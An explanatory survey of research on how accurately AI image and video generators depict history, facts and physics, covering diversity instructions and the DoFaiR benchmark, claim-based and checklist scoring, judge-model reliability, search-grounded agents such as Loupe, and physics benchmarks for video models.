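### The factuality tax

Researchers can separate the two causes by giving a generator the same prompt with and without a diversity instruction. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. Their benchmark, DoFaiR, has 756 cases, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each case names a historical event and a group who took part in it, and records which races or genders the group included and which was most common.

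GPT-4o proposed the events and groups, a program retrieved Wikipedia passages about them, and GPT-4o used the passages to label each case. The paper calls the cases "meticulously fact-checked", but people checked only 130 of them. Two volunteers found that about 93% of the labels they checked were correct.

The researchers asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 to show the faces of each group. They then repeated the request with one of two additions. The first asked for people "from diverse racial groups" (or gender groups), and the second added the condition "if all individuals can be" a member of the group irrespective of race or gender. FairFace, a program that classifies faces, sorted the people in the pictures into seven races and two genders. Two of the scores for race are

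accuracy = (races correctly shown + races correctly left out) / 7

surplus = (races shown − races really involved) / 7

Suppose everyone in a group was white, and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people. It correctly includes one of the seven races and leaves out four, so its accuracy is 5/7, or 71%. It wrongly adds two, so its surplus is 2/7, or 29%. A plainly wrong picture can therefore still get a high accuracy score. The table shows DALL-E 3's average scores for race, with and without the remedies the researchers tried.

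| DALL-E 3 | Accuracy, first instruction | Accuracy, second instruction | Surplus, first instruction | Surplus, second instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity instruction only | 56.6% | 56.4% | 28.4% | 31.0% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 64.8% | 62.9% | 21.1% | 23.5% |
| With recalled facts | 66.1% | 60.9% | 22.0% | 26.3% |
| With retrieved facts | 68.6% | 69.5% | 15.0% | 14.4% |

Without any diversity instruction, DALL-E 3's accuracy was 64.9% and the surplus was 19.0%. The model got about two and a half of the seven races wrong in an average picture, and about three when the researchers asked for diversity. Mistakes by FairFace may account for some of these errors. OpenAI's prompt rewriting may account for others, since users had reported that DALL-E 3 added ethnicities to their prompts. But Stable Diffusion, which doesn't rewrite prompts, had a similar accuracy of 63.7% without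 an instruction. Its accuracy fell less, to 60.8% with one instruction and 58.6% with the other.

The paper's summary gives a more dramatic figure, a 182% increase in divergence from the real level of diversity. This is the average of four relative increases in DALL-E 3's surplus. The two for race are 50% and 63%, while the two for gender are over 300%, mainly because the gender surplus started at only 5.2%. The gender results are less reliable than those for race, partly because one set of DALL-E 3's gender scores is identical to a set for Stable Diffusion, which looks like a copying error.

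The diversity instructions increased the number of races shown in 54.7% of the race cases, and accuracy fell in about two-thirds of these. In the rest, accuracy held steady or improved, presumably because some of the real groups were more mixed than DALL-E 3 had drawn them without the instructions.

### Looking up the facts first

In Wan and colleagues' remedy, a language model establishes who took part before the generator draws the image. Depending on the version, the language model either recalls the facts from its training or summarises passages that a program retrieves from Wikipedia. The facts then go into the image prompt along with the diversity instruction.

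Retrieval worked best for race, raising accuracy above what DALL-E 3 achieved without any diversity instruction. This suggests it corrected some of DALL-E 3's own mistakes as well as those the instruction caused. Recalled facts also raised accuracy above that level with the first instruction, but not with the second.

However, the comparison is biased in favour of retrieval. The program searched Wikipedia with queries made in the same way as those used to label the cases, and GPT-4o interpreted the passages both times. A mistake in Wikipedia, or in GPT-4o's reading of it, could therefore count as a correct answer. Even with this advantage, the pictures got about two of the seven races wrong on average.

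The researchers also told the language model to think step by step, without asking it to look for facts. They present this as a failure, because the model could infer that only men had taken part in an event and then plan to add women anyway. For race, though, step-by-step reasoning recovered most of the accuracy lost to the diversity instruction.

### What newer generators do

OpenAI later added a test for what it calls "ahistorical and unrealistic bias". The test uses prompts that should have only one demographic answer, such as "the founding fathers", and measures how often the people in the pictures match it. DALL-E 3 scored 92%, and the image generator that OpenAI released in March 2025 scored 97%. OpenAI doesn't say how many prompts it used. DALL-E 3 did much worse on DoFaiR, but DoFaiR includes mixed groups and takes off marks for every wrong race in a picture.

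The 2025 generator also drew a wider range of people when the prompt left race open. A white person appeared in 67% of its single-person pictures, compared with 90% of DALL-E 3's. So OpenAI increased both variety for open prompts and accuracy for historical ones, which a single instruction to vary everybody can't do.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a generator that can reason and search the web before it draws, much like Wan and colleagues' remedy. The scores from 2024 and 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to current products.

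Some of the old causes remain. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that OpenAI's service for developers still rewrites image prompts automatically, though developers can read the rewritten prompts. It also cites a user of Adobe's generator, Firefly, who complained in September 2025 about unwanted mixtures of people in historical illustrations despite explicit instructions, but one complaint doesn't show how often this happens.

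### Accuracy, representation and the request

People disagree about what a generator should do, even when it has the facts. Raghavan holds that a picture of people in a particular historical context should be accurate. This view is easiest to defend for named people and well-documented groups. A picture of a racially mixed unit of Nazi soldiers misrepresents how the soldiers looked and hides the racism of the regime they served.

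An accurate portrait also needs more than the right race. Asmelash and Brown (2026), in *Trump's Freedom 250 gives the founders an AI glow-up*, describe a portrait of the physician Benjamin Rush on the website of Freedom 250, which is marking the 250th anniversary of American independence. In it, Rush has a porcelain-smooth brow, glossy curls and a straight, regular nose. The portrait would get full marks on DoFaiR because it shows a white man, but the objection to a Black Washington, that he didn't look like that, also applies to a beautified Rush. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (2024) warns that generators may shift a person's features towards those more common in the training data, including stereotypically white ideals of attractiveness. That may have happened to Rush, or somebody may have asked for a flattering picture.

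The case for wider representation is strongest where records are sparse or biased. Most of the world's farmers in the 17th century lived in Asia, and hardly any of them sat for a portrait, yet FLUX.1 greatly over-represented white people in HistVis's pictures of farming. For a prompt like "a farmer in the 17th century", showing a range of people would be more accurate than the generator's default. It would also avoid treating a white man as the normal farmer and everyone else as an exception that the user has to request.

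It is still unclear how wide a range of people a generator should show. Conitzer and Leben give the example of American doctors, of whom 6% are Black, compared with 14% of the population. A generator could make 6% of its doctors Black to match the profession, 14% to match the population, or 20% to give five racial groups equal shares. With no correction, the share might be below 6%. They think the first two are the best candidates, but they allow that one could argue for going further to compensate for past unfairness. Nobody has figures this exact for 17th-century farmers, so a generator would have to rely on rough estimates.

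Thin records also make invention harder to detect. Greene (2026), in *AI Accounts Are Inventing Fake Black History and Teaching It to Millions*, objects to accounts that make up Black history for viewers who can't check it. A picture of an imagined farmer can illustrate what historians know about farming, but it can't be evidence of who farmed. Where records do exist, a publisher can include more of the people they document without changing anybody's face. The Freedom 250 gallery includes only one Black woman, the poet Phillis Wheatley.

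A third view is that a figure's appearance should depend on the request. On this view, a generator should show a white man for "a portrait of George Washington", but for "George Washington in the original Broadway production of *Hamilton*" it should show Christopher Jackson, the Black actor who played him. OpenAI's policy partly follows this view. The company expects its generator to respect any race or gender that the user specifies, even if the result is historically inaccurate.

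Some requests are harder to classify. In January 2025 a user asked Gemini to suggest actors to play the last emperor of China and told it not to rely on stereotypes. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) report in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that its suggestions included Benedict Cumberbatch. They treat this as a failure to recognise when differences between groups matter. But they also distinguish questions of fact from questions of value, and who should play the emperor is a question of value. Jackson doesn't look like Washington either, and people who accept his casting but reject Cumberbatch's usually do so because white actors have often taken Asian roles, not because of what the emperor looked like.

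Huang and colleagues prove that a model has to choose between accuracy and variety if it faces only one kind of question. Suppose each question has *k* possible answers, one of them correct, and a model is right a share *a* of the time. Let variety be 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it gives all *k* equally often. Then

variety ≤ −[*a* log *a* + (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1))] / log *k*.

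With four possible races and 90% accuracy, a model's variety score can't exceed 0.31. But this limit applies only when both scores come from the same prompts. A model that identifies which prompts have one right answer can be accurate on those and varied on the rest.

Telling a model to pay attention to group differences isn't enough to teach this. When Wang and colleagues gave language models such instructions, the models distinguished between groups more often both where they should and where they shouldn't. Splitting the task works better. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten language models decide whether group differences mattered before answering the question. Of the five methods compared, this one helped models recognize relevant differences best in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. The tests covered questions of value in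 text, not historical pictures, and giving a model the correct first decision didn't always improve its answer.

Interpreting every request correctly doesn't determine how a generator's pictures are used later. Somebody may ask for a Black George Washington for a theatre poster and get one. If the picture then appears elsewhere captioned "George Washington", viewers won't see the original request, and any generator later trained on the picture will lack that context too.

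## How is the accuracy of generated images and video measured, and does looking facts up improve it?

To score a generated image or video for accuracy, a researcher first has to work out what it would lead a viewer to believe, because it can mislead people without stating a claim that can be checked. For example, someone who watches a generated clip of a Viking raid may wrongly conclude that Vikings wore horned helmets, even if nobody in the clip mentions them.

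The right score also depends on the request. Horned helmets are a mistake in a clip about how Vikings fought but belong in a clip of the first Bayreuth production of Wagner's *Ring*, so a measure that always marked them wrong would penalise a generator for depicting fiction correctly.

Most measures of generated video avoid both problems by scoring how the video looks, such as how sharp and steady it is. This misses factual errors. In *Knowledge-Intensive Video Generation*, Wang and Chen (2026) asked for a video on setting up mobile service on a Google Pixel 10, and one convincing result showed someone inserting a SIM card, although the correct setup on that phone is done in software.

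### Counting the claims

Wang and Chen's method turns a video into a list of statements and checks each one. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro does most of the work:

1. It watches the video and writes down the claims it finds. Each is a single factual statement that somebody could check.
2. Working from the text alone, it marks every claim as correct, incorrect or uncertain. It relies on what it learned in training and doesn't search.
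3. A program then calculates

factual precision = correct claims / all claims.

Suppose a user asks how a Viking crew set out on a raid, and Gemini finds eight claims in the generated clip. It marks six as correct: the hull has overlapping planks, the ship has one square sail, the steering oar is on the right-hand side, the shields are round, the men carry spears, and their axes have iron blades. It marks the horned helmets as incorrect and can't determine whether the men would have worn dark paint around their eyes. The clip's factual precision is 6/8, or 75%.

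That figure depends a lot on how Gemini words the claims. If it wrote only that the men wear helmets, the mistake would not be counted and the score would rise to 87.5%. If it listed the captain's horns and the crew's horns separately, the score would fall to 67%. A clip that showed only the ship under sail might score 100% without answering the question. Wang and Chen therefore added a helpfulness score, based on Gemini's rating of how relevant, complete and clear the video is.

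Their benchmark has 1,080 requests in 18 subject areas, taken from the how-to website wikiHow. Because of the cost, they tested nine generators on only 54 of the requests, asking for videos of about a minute. The table shows seven of the nine generators, with a standard visual quality score for comparison.

| Generator | Factual precision | Helpfulness | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | 86.8% | 76.2% | 80.5 |
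| HappyHorse 1.0 | 83.2% | 61.6% | 80.9 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 82.3% | 69.9% | 79.5 |
| Wan 2.2 | 73.1% | 48.4% | 80.5 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 63.2% | 32.9% | 80.4 |
| LongCat-Video | 50.8% | 15.3% | 79.7 |
| LongLive 1.0 | 46.5% | 15.9% | 78.0 |

The nine generators scored almost the same on the visual measure, but the most accurate was nearly twice as accurate as the least. LongLive even had the sharpest pictures, partly because its videos had little movement. Accuracy also varied by subject, from an average of 87.8% for arts and entertainment to 29.0% for education and communications. Videos about cars, which are useful only if each part is in the right place, averaged 39.9%.

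To test whether the scores match human judgement, Wang and Chen showed people 108 pairs of videos and asked which video in each pair had fewer or less serious factual errors. Factual precision matched their choice 70.8% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the best visual measure and 50% for guessing. Only one person judged each pair, so the 70.8% can't be compared with how often two people would agree.

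Two of the videos that scored 100% contained visible errors. In one, about depositing a cheque with a banking app, the screen showed the front of the cheque twice. Gemini described this as the front and back, then correctly confirmed that the app requires both. In the other, a blood pressure monitor had the wrong display and buttons for its model. Gemini wrote only that the device has a digital display and an arm cuff, which is true of the real one. The same thing could easily happen with history, because a description like "the men wear cloaks" is true of many centuries, whatever the cloaks in the video look like.

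In a test with four of the generators, showing Gemini a still or a short clip alongside the claim it was checking lowered agreement with people from 70.4% to 58.3%. Wang and Chen suspect that the picture brings in other objects and actions, so that Gemini is no longer checking one thing at a time.

Gemini also wrote the outlines for the videos. If it has learned something false, it may include the error in an outline and later mark it as correct. This matters less for phones than for conventions such as the horned helmet.

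The benchmark avoids the problem of fiction by including only requests with a verifiable answer. The method could probably handle fiction if each claim named the work it came from. "Vikings wore horned helmets" is false, but a judge can check "Hunding wears a horned helmet in the 1876 *Ring*" against the costume designs. The judge would have to recognise from the request whether to write a claim about the real world or about a work of fiction.

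### Using a checklist

A checklist applies the same questions, fixed in advance, to every picture. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides a 56-item checklist and 1,000 prompts in Chinese and English. The items range from noise and lighting to text and comic design. One is used to check whether the picture accurately reflects "the iconic elements of a specific historical period", including its technology, clothing, architecture and way of life.

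A judge model gives each item 0 for a clear defect, 1 for a pass or 2 for excellence, and a program converts these to 0, 60 and 100. The program leaves out any item the judge marks as not applicable. The program averages the items within each of 23 groups, then the groups within five main categories, then the categories.

This averaging gives historical accuracy very little weight. The period item is one of five on knowledge of the world, which form one of three groups in the category for real-world fidelity. If every item applies, failing the period item instead of passing it lowers a picture's score by 60/(5 × 3 × 5), or 0.8 points out of 100. If it is the only knowledge item that applies, failing it lowers the score by 4 points. An attractive picture that shows the wrong century can still score well, so anyone interested in history would do better to look at the period score by itself.

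"Iconic" is also ambiguous here. It could mean what a period really had or what people picture when they think of it. People probably associate Vikings with horns more than anything else, so a judge using the second meaning would reward an image for following that convention.

The checklist allows for fiction. Its item on animals covers only real ones, so a dragon needn't lower the score. A separate item covers whether an invented scene is consistent with itself. That is a weaker test than matching the story, since a picture of Hogwarts as a glass tower could be consistent and still contradict the books. The checklist also leaves the judge to decide whether a prompt such as "a Viking warrior" is about history, fantasy or both.

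The judge is a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B that Li and colleagues trained on over 130,000 pictures scored by 80 art academy graduates. At least three of them scored each picture, without knowing which generator had made it. When the judge ranked 18 generators, its ranking correlated with that of human experts at 0.92 for Chinese prompts and 0.90 for English ones, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

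Those figures are high, but they describe rankings based on averages over 1,000 prompts. A judge could get many pictures wrong and still rank the generators correctly if its mistakes affected them all about equally. Li and colleagues don't report a correlation for the period item alone. Photographers and painters are also well qualified to judge lighting, but they may be no better than anyone else at telling which period a coat comes from.

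### Do the judges notice a drone in 1900?

Both methods depend on a vision-language model recognising what is wrong with a picture. In *AnachroBench*, Park, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested this with errors that should be easy to find. They collected photographs taken in eight countries between 1870 and 1929. A Gemini model then edited each one to include an object that nobody used before 1930, such as a drone, golf cart or helicopter. Two people checked every edited picture and rejected any in which the object looked out of scale or badly pasted in, which left 1,600 pairs of original and edited photographs.

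The benchmark has three measures:

- Object perception: the model answers whether the object is in the picture. It must say no for the original and yes for the edited version.
- Consistency: given a country and a period, the model answers whether the scene fits them. It must say yes for the original and no for the edited version.
- Conditional consistency: this counts only edited pictures in which the model saw the object, and gives the share that it called inconsistent with the period.

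If a model detects the drone in 80 of 100 edited pictures and rejects 60 of those 80 scenes, its conditional consistency is 75%. The most revealing mistakes are the 20 pictures in which the model reports a drone but still accepts the scene as, say, France before 1920.

Park and colleagues give the first two measures by country. The table averages them over all the pairs.

| Judge | Object perception | Consistency | Conditional consistency |
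|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 88% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 80% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 82% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63% | 56% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 66% | 74% |
| CogVLM2-19B | 78% | 50% | 64% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 93% | 20% | 23% |

Llama was better than any other model in the table at seeing the objects, but worst at concluding from them that a scene should be rejected. When they had seen the object, the Gemini models rejected a slightly larger share of the scenes than people did. Three human evaluators judged 40 pairs from each country and accepted more than a quarter of the edited Dutch scenes in which they had noticed the object.

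Gemini models also chose the photographs and objects, which might have helped Gemini as a judge. Park and colleagues had an OpenAI generator redo some of the editing, and Gemini still came first among the models they retested, but the photographs and objects were still the ones Gemini models had chosen. In another check, they added objects that did fit the period. The four commercial models accepted 84% to 100% of these scenes, so they weren't rejecting scenes just because they looked edited.

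The models made many more mistakes with some objects than with others. On average, the 18 models in the study rejected 60% of the scenes in which they had detected a helicopter, but only 20% of those in which they had detected a traffic cone. Cones are so ordinary that models may not take into account that they had to be invented.

To find the cause of the errors, the researchers picked 84 difficult pairs and prompted six models to list the evidence for their answers. That evidence included the added object for 165 of 175 correct answers but only 28 of 329 wrong ones. The models could detect the object when asked about it directly, but apparently didn't take it into account when judging the whole scene.

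The researchers then added a note to the question identifying the object and giving the date it came into use. GPT-4o's score on these pairs rose from 10.7% to 92.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 72.6% to 91.7%, while Llama's stayed at 4.8%. Because the note also drew attention to the object, we can't tell whether GPT-4o had lacked the date or overlooked the object. Either way, asking about each suspicious object separately, as De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić do, should catch more errors than asking whether a picture looks right for its period.

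The study didn't include the latest models, which may do better. But the benchmark tests only for very obvious errors, since every added object dates from after 1930. It doesn't test for subtler errors, such as a bonnet that is twenty years too late or a costume that existed only in films.

### Kinder than history students

A judge that notices errors may still penalize them too lightly. In *Bringing Rome to Life*, Ströbel, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared language models with 21 advanced history students. DALL-E 3 made 600 pictures of scenes from 20 scholarly works on two Roman occasions, the triumph (a victory procession) and the Lupercalia (a fertility festival). The students and three models rated how well pictures matched their prompts on a scale from 1 to 5.

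| Average rating | Triumph | Lupercalia |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 3.46 | 3.31 |
| GPT-4o | 4.09 | 3.68 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.60 | 3.03 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.91 | 3.81 |

The models were more generous in every case except Gemini's ratings of the Lupercalia. GPT-4o gave the same rating as the student 30% of the time and exactly one point more 31% of the time. Ratings that are too high can still put pictures in the right order, but GPT-4o agreed with the student's order only slightly more often than chance. Shown two pictures made from the same prompt, it preferred the same one as the student in 57.4% of 1,505 comparisons.

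Ströbel and colleagues also tried a checklist. GPT-3.5 turned each prompt into yes-or-no questions, and GPT-4o answered them. The checklist gave one picture 5% of the possible points, although a student had given it 4 out of 5, and gave full marks to another that a student had given 3.

Some of this disagreement may come from the students' ratings. Because of a software setting, almost no picture was rated by more than one student, so the study can't show how much they agreed with one another. The students also rated only how well each picture matched its prompt. If a picture included everything the prompt mentioned but filled the rest of the street with the wrong buildings, the rating scale didn't cover that error.

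Wang and Chen's 70.8% and Ströbel and colleagues' 57.4% come from different tasks and models, so the difference doesn't measure progress. Neither figure is high enough to trust a model's judgment of a single picture.

### Pictures of what somebody remembers

A picture of a refugee's childhood based on an oral history should follow what the person remembers and show the right kind of street for the time and place. Park, Koo and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Lost When Memory Becomes Media?*, tried to measure both kinds of accuracy. They took three-minute passages from 82 recorded interviews with members of diaspora communities and turned each passage into a sequence of six pictures.

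One study compared two systems that drew scenes from a passage of a speaker's memories. The first summarised the passage as a single story and drew scenes from that. The second split the passage into six remembered episodes, worked out the historical and cultural background, and checked its facts before drawing. The researchers scored the results on 15 measures, including how plausible the dress and architecture were and whether invented details stayed within what the speaker had said.

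One measure covers a depiction convention, the tendency of image generators to show refugees as lone figures, often at borders or in dark rooms, whatever the person described. The second system avoided this slightly better, scoring 3.78 out of 5 compared with 3.45. The scores for period and regional accuracy were 4.05 and 4.07, so the extra background research made no measurable difference there. The study suggests that how well the setting fits the period depends largely on the image generator's own abilities.

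The study can't show whether the score of 4 out of 5 is accurate, because the only judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash and a closely related Gemini model generated the pictures. If both models share an error about what a 1950s harbour looked like, the judge will rate the harbour as plausible. It rated everything ten times, but this shows only how consistent its ratings are. The researchers plan to ask oral historians and members of the communities, who could say whether a kitchen looks like the ones they remember.

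### Searching before drawing

Grounding ties a model's output to evidence outside the model, so a system can use facts it hasn't learned. Wan and colleagues' remedy for portraits did this by adding retrieved facts to image prompts. *Loupe* (Zeng, An and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to video and looks up pictures as well as facts.

Loupe is an agent, a language model that decides for itself which tools to use and when. It can search for text, search for images and open web pages. In one case it had to work out which chemical element a request referred to, and then plan a video of the nuclear reaction that produces it:

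1. It works out what it doesn't know, such as the name of the element, the reaction, and what to show on screen.
2. It searches for text. The clues lead to the physicist Niels Bohr, and so to bohrium.
3. It checks the reaction. Physicists at the GSI laboratory in Germany made bohrium by combining nuclei of bismuth and chromium.
4. It searches for images and chooses one that fits.
5. It writes a detailed prompt that puts the events in order, and sends this to a video generator together with the chosen picture.

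Searching alone doesn't guarantee the right answer. A comparison agent with more conventional training guessed early that the element was francium. It kept searching on that assumption even when the results pointed to bohrium, and put the wrong labels in its plan.

Loupe's training was meant to prevent this. Zeng and colleagues collected about 16,000 examples of Gemini 3.1 Pro carrying out such searches and trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to imitate them. For every request, a language model first listed what the video would have to get right, without giving the answers. A judge model then gave each step of a search a credit of

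credit = 1 + the sum of its bonuses and penalties,

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 2. In one example, a step that repeated a failed attempt to browse an archive got 0.50, and a step that found the right page got 1.60. The model learned more from steps with higher credit. In a second stage, it practised on 2,000 new requests and learned from the credits its own steps earned. The whole procedure never required anybody to render a video, which would have been slow and expensive.

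Loupe was tested on 150 new requests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the videos out of 100. Visual correctness, which makes up 40% of the overall score, measures whether things look right compared with reference pictures. The same generator, MiniMax H3, made all the videos in the table.

| What the generator received | Visual correctness | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| The original request | 8.0 | 32.8 |
| A request rewritten by a language model | 8.0 | 35.4 |
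| A plan from an untrained search agent | 29.3 | 49.4 |
| A plan from Loupe | 63.3 | 70.7 |
| A plan from Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.7 | 72.1 |

Rewriting the request without searching did not improve visual correctness. A longer description doesn't help if neither the language model nor the generator has information about what the thing looks like. Adding search more than tripled the visual correctness score even without special training, and the training then doubled it. With two other generators, Loupe raised the overall score from 36.4 to 70.6 and from 48.9 to 69.6.

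Gemini was Loupe's teacher model and was also used to judge the videos, so its judgements might have favoured videos planned the way it would plan them. But five human raters also compared 300 pairs of videos made with and without Loupe, without knowing which was which. They chose the Loupe video 82% of the time, and 89% of the time on visual correctness.

Zeng and colleagues also ran Loupe on Wang and Chen's benchmark, where it raised MiniMax H3's factual precision from 74.1% to 83.1%, compared with 97.8% for a human reference. Wang and Chen had originally given the same generator 86.8% without any searching. Zeng and colleagues got their lower starting figure by scoring the published videos again with the benchmark's own code. Rescoring lowered factual precision by 12.7 percentage points, more than Loupe's gain, and lowered the helpfulness score from 76.2% to 50.9%. They warn that such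 results may differ somewhat from the original ones, but don't explain the gap. Their before-and-after comparison is still reasonable because they intended to score both sides in the same way, but it isn't safe to compare factual precision across papers.

A generator can also make mistakes when following a correct plan. In Wang and Chen's tests, a plan for changing the air filter in a Toyota included opening the passenger's door, but the video showed the driver's side. Another generator put an HP logo on a Canon printer. Loupe's reference pictures should help with logos, but probably less with showing the correct side of the car.

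### What a search brings back

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that Loupe depends on how reliable its search results are. For history, a genuine result can still be the wrong kind of source. A search for pictures of Queen Charlotte may return 18th-century portraits, stills of Golda Rosheuvel in *Bridgerton*, and perhaps generated images, and all of them may be labeled with the queen's name. No photographs of the queen exist, so an agent that picks the sharpest photograph will choose one of the actress.

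Choosing a portrait can also mislead the agent, because a court painter may have flattered the sitter. The agent still needs source awareness, but while reading search results instead of during training.

One of Loupe's test requests shows why a simple ban on fiction wouldn't work. The request is for two characters from the video game *Honkai: Star Rail* in a boardroom, with the correct name of the department they lead on a display. Pictures from the game are the best evidence for these characters, although pictures from fiction would be misleading for Queen Charlotte. The department's name only has to be true in the game's story.

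Search has one advantage over training on rewritten captions, which often leave out a picture's source. An agent that finds the picture on the web can open the page it appears on, which may well name the actress or the painter. Loupe has a tool for opening pages, and its training rewards using it to resolve an ambiguity.

An agent may not use that information, however. The judge in Loupe's training compares each step with the request and with what the agent has found so far. An agent that found a film still and copied it accurately might earn credit for good use of evidence, unless the judge detected that the image came from a film. Systems that work with text have made similar mistakes. Google's search summaries repeated a joke about eating rocks that the search had found, and most models in the SMeL Test accepted a short story as a source when nothing better was available.

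The scoring can go wrong in the same way. If the reference pictures for Queen Charlotte were also stills from *Bridgerton*, a judge would give full marks to an image with the actress's face. People checked Zeng and colleagues' reference pictures and removed those that didn't match the request, but a benchmark about historical figures would also need someone to check each picture's source.

*AnachroBench* suggests how to build such a test, because it gives a model credit only for getting both pictures in a pair right. Researchers could pair requests in the same way, asking for Queen Charlotte at her coronation in 1761 and for Queen Charlotte in *Bridgerton*. A system that always copied portraits of her, or always copied stills from the show, would fail one of the two requests and get no credit.

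## Do video generators learn how the world works or how it is filmed?

A reference portrait can show a video generator Queen Charlotte's face, but the generator must have learned from footage how a dress like hers moves when the wearer turns. Many developers think generators learn much more than that from footage. OpenAI called its 2024 technical report on the generator Sora "Video Generation Models as World Simulators", according to the robotics review *A Survey* (2025). *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) says such models learn physical principles purely from huge amounts of video. Its example is Google's Veo 3, which can generate a basketball that bounces downstairs and deforms realistically when it lands.

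A world model is a learned representation of how the world is and changes, good enough to predict what would happen next. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) explains that earlier world models came paired with an agent, which could practise inside the model before acting in reality. The chipmaker NVIDIA has a similar use in mind in *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025). Its model W predicts the next frame of a video as

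x̂ₜ₊₁ = W(x₀, …, xₜ, cₜ),

where x₀ to xₜ are the frames so far and cₜ is whatever acts on the scene, such as a robot's movement. A developer could then try out a robot's plan in generated video before risking the robot. For that purpose, it matters a lot whether W has learned how cups fall or how cups fall in films.

### What the camera adds

Films often show events differently from how they happen in the world. A cut can take the viewer from a kitchen to a savanna between one frame and the next. Slow motion stretches a punch over several seconds. Film crews often burn petrol to get an orange fireball, whereas a high explosive mostly produces a flash and a lot of dust. Spaceships roar past in space, where sound can't travel, and a cartoon coyote runs off a cliff and falls only when he looks down.

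Filmmakers also point the camera at whatever matters to the story. A vase at the edge of a table is far more likely to fall on screen than in somebody's living room. Every fall may be physically accurate, but a model trained on this footage will predict too many broken vases.

Something similar may explain two examples in *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026). Asked for a stationary rubber duck on a table, the open generator Wan 2.2 added a hand that came into the shot and touched the duck. People seldom publish videos in which nothing happens, so a generator has few examples of a duck sitting undisturbed. Another generator, asked for a teapot turning in front of a mirror, zoomed in on the teapot, although the prompt specified no camera movement.

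### Copying the nearest case

Film conventions would matter less if a generator could work out the underlying physical laws. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether generators can do this by training them from scratch on simple simulated scenes of coloured balls rather than filmed footage. In one scene a ball moved at a constant speed, in another two balls collided, and in a third a ball flew sideways and fell. Each generator was given the first three frames and had to generate the rest.

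The researchers measured the average difference between a ball's velocity in the generated video and in the simulator. For the ball at constant speed, their main large model had an error of 0.012 when the test resembled the training videos, almost as low as the 0.010 error from measuring the true video. When the ball's size and speed were outside the training range, the error was 0.427. A hundred times more training videos and a model about fourteen times bigger did not reliably reduce it.

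Further experiments suggested that the models were instead imitating similar examples from their training data. Kang and colleagues trained a model on balls with speeds of 2.5 to 4, and when they then showed it slower balls, it tended to speed them up. When the training set also included mirror images of the videos, a slow ball sometimes turned round and rolled back. No law of motion predicts this reversal, but the model may have treated a ball moving the other way as the closest match.

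Another model was trained on red balls and blue squares. When shown a red square, it turned the square into a ball, and it made the equivalent change in all 1,400 tests. It apparently matched each test to the nearest training case by colour and ignored shape. Across all the comparisons, colour had the most influence, followed by size, speed and shape.

The simulator had no cuts, slow motion or staging, so accurate footage alone isn't enough to make a model find the law. But the models were small and trained on toy scenes, and the results are now two years old. *PhysWeep* (2026) tried to find the same copying in open generators, which proved hard. Only one clip passed its checks in 110 attempts to get LTX-Video to show a pendulum swinging at rates outside the chosen range.

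### Realistic and wrong

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) tested the question on real footage instead, with a benchmark called Physics-IQ. It has 66 experiments with solids, fluids, heat, light and magnets, such as a row of falling dominoes, each filmed from three angles. A generator receives a description and the opening of the video, or just a single frame, and must produce the next five seconds. A program then compares where, when and how much things move in the generated and real videos, and measures how closely the pictures match.

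The creators also filmed every experiment twice, because even a real experiment never repeats exactly. The similarity between the two takes counts as a full score. If the areas of movement overlap by 80% between the two real takes, and by 40% between a real and a generated video, the generator scores 50% on that measure.

The benchmark's best-known finding is that visual realism and physical accuracy are largely uncorrelated. For example, a realistic-looking video of dominoes may show them falling the wrong way.

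Rädsch and colleagues audited the benchmark and found that the test itself caused some of the errors. Of 198 test videos, 69 had unclear prompts and 59 contained irrelevant movement that affected the scores. For example, one original prompt left out how fast a tennis ball was rolling, so nobody could have predicted how it would affect the rubber duck in its path. They rewrote the prompts as exam questions that describe the set-up fully without giving away the answer, because a prompt that included the duck falling over would test only whether the generator follows instructions.

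They also added filming directions to every prompt, specifying a "static locked-off single-shot", filmed in real time, of a realistic scientific demonstration. The new prompts raised the scores of five of the six generators they tested. OpenAI's Sora 2 gained most, largely because its camera moved less. Its earlier score was therefore low partly because of how it filmed the experiment, rather than what it had learned about physics.

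With all the corrections, xAI's Grok Imagine and HunyuanVideo 1.5 overtook Wan 2.2, the previous leader. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 came fourth, Sora 2 fifth and P-Video last. The old and new rankings correlated at only 0.65. Sora 2 also did notably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025, so a score for a commercial generator may not hold for long.

### Where current generators stand

Other tests from 2026 also show that video generators are better at appearance than at physics. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) breaks a prompt into questions about the objects, the actions and the physics, and checks each against the video. Sora 2 and Veo 3 scored much higher than two open generators, but even they did much better on the objects than on what the objects did.

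| Generator | Objects | Actions | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Veo 3 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

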